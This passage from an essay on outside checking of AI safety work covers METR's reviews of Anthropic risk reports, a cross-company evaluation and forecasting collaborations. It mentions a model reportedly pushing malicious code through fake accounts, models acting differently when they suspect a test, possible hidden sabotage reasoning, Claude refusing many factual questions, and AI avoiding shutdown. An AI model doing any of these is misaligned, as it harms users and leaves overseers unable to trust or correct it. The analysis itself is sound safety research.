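Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also mentioned the possibility of a test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. This is a factual dispute that researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal activity associated with test awareness and checking whether the newer models still behave well.

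Such an experiment would need careful controls, because steering can change more than its target. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. If a model behaved badly while its suspicion was suppressed, someone could attribute the behaviour to the steering.

### Rivals and outsiders check the work

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results together in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

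Each company gave its competitor's researchers a chance to publish embarrassing findings, which took some trust. But the companies did not agree beforehand on a common set of tests or on what result would count against either company's methods. For example, people who disagree about whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer will rank the models differently on factual accuracy. Both companies have since released several newer models, so the findings are mostly of historical interest.

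Outside reviewers have gone further with Anthropic, which publishes arguments that the risk from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its case on misalignment into numbered claims, so a reviewer can accept one and dispute another. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

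METR has generally accepted Anthropic's conclusions while finding weaknesses in the arguments for them. METR (2025) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model might in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss. METR (2026) worried in March that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened the assessment. METR was more confident in its conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

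METR also published its reviews of the original and revised versions of that report, and did much the same for another report in May (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded, unlike the Royal Society's readers when Fisher refereed Neyman and Pearson.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published the most critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not sure that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

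This kind of agreement is more useful than a shared verdict because it identifies what would change the reviewers' minds. If they are reassured mainly because models can't yet do enough harm, that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need better alignment training or better evidence to support the same conclusion.

Secrecy limits how much outsiders can check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The following month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had seen much more of the company's private data. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

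The reviewers with more access could therefore show readers less of their evidence. They could still publish their main conclusions, including one that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A sceptical outsider can't check the reasoning behind this finding the way Arslan checked the study of income and happiness.

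The closest thing to an intercomparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so one outside group looked at four competitors during the same month. The climate centres in CMIP let any researcher use their output, but AI companies have far more to lose by doing that, because a detailed account of what a model can do, or how its developers made it, may help a competitor.

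### Sceptics and worriers

Forecasters have tried a more direct kind of adversarial collaboration. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records, while the worried group were mainly specialists in AI risk. Over eight weeks they read one another's arguments, talked, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

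At the start, the median worrier gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a 160-fold difference.

The dispute was more than a misunderstanding. Many sceptics thought AI might cause terrible harm over a much longer period, but doubted that such large changes would come this century. They also wanted stronger evidence before assuming a risk higher than the low historical rate of such catastrophes. The worriers thought the past was a poor guide to the risk from a system more capable than people.

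The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would come soon and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even answering that question would have closed only a small part of the gap on average. Unlike Meselson and Stahl, who could photograph their DNA bands within days, these forecasters disagreed about the rest of the century and had no short experiment that both sides thought decisive.

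In 2025 two other groups looked for common ground instead. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI overtaking people within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In November some members of each group published a joint statement. They agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that alignment was unsolved, and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They also agreed that if very strong general AI arrived and spread in 2027, it would not be a normal technology.

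The two groups disagree partly about when such systems will arrive and partly about how quickly people would put them to use. Both also expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks soon, so neither can cite a model doing so as evidence against the other.

### Consensus documents and grants

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 set out shared research priorities. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments contributed, including some from the United States and China. The document sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It identifies work that even competitors would want done, such as developing better ways to measure danger.

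Like the Common Model of Cognition, it gives rival groups a shared outline without choosing between them. A theorist and an interpretability researcher can both find their work in it. This helps a funder see what is missing, but a list that includes everyone's agenda doesn't help the funder decide which one to cut.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, instead reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, without recommending particular policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the review by more than 100 experts. The report resembles an IPCC assessment, and might likewise give researchers a reason to produce comparable results. But the IPCC can spend several years on an assessment without its subject changing much, whereas Bengio's team found a year too long to wait and issued two updates between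 its first and second yearly reports.

Funders could do more to make rival researchers compare their work. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offered computing power and grants of up to £1 million, and invited proposals from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

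These terms are closer to Warren Weaver's than to DARPA's. A group has to persuade the funders that its proposal is good but does not have to beat a rival's score, so the project can support theory and other small agendas. It can also bring in people whose reputations are not tied to an existing agenda, like Delbrück in phage research.

Groups that each pursue their own proposal may produce results nobody can compare. An alignment funder could offer computing power to groups that run a common test, as the Department of Energy did with climate modellers. But the funder's grantees would mostly have to use models that anyone can download, because even a £1 million grant doesn't entitle a researcher to see inside a company's newest system.
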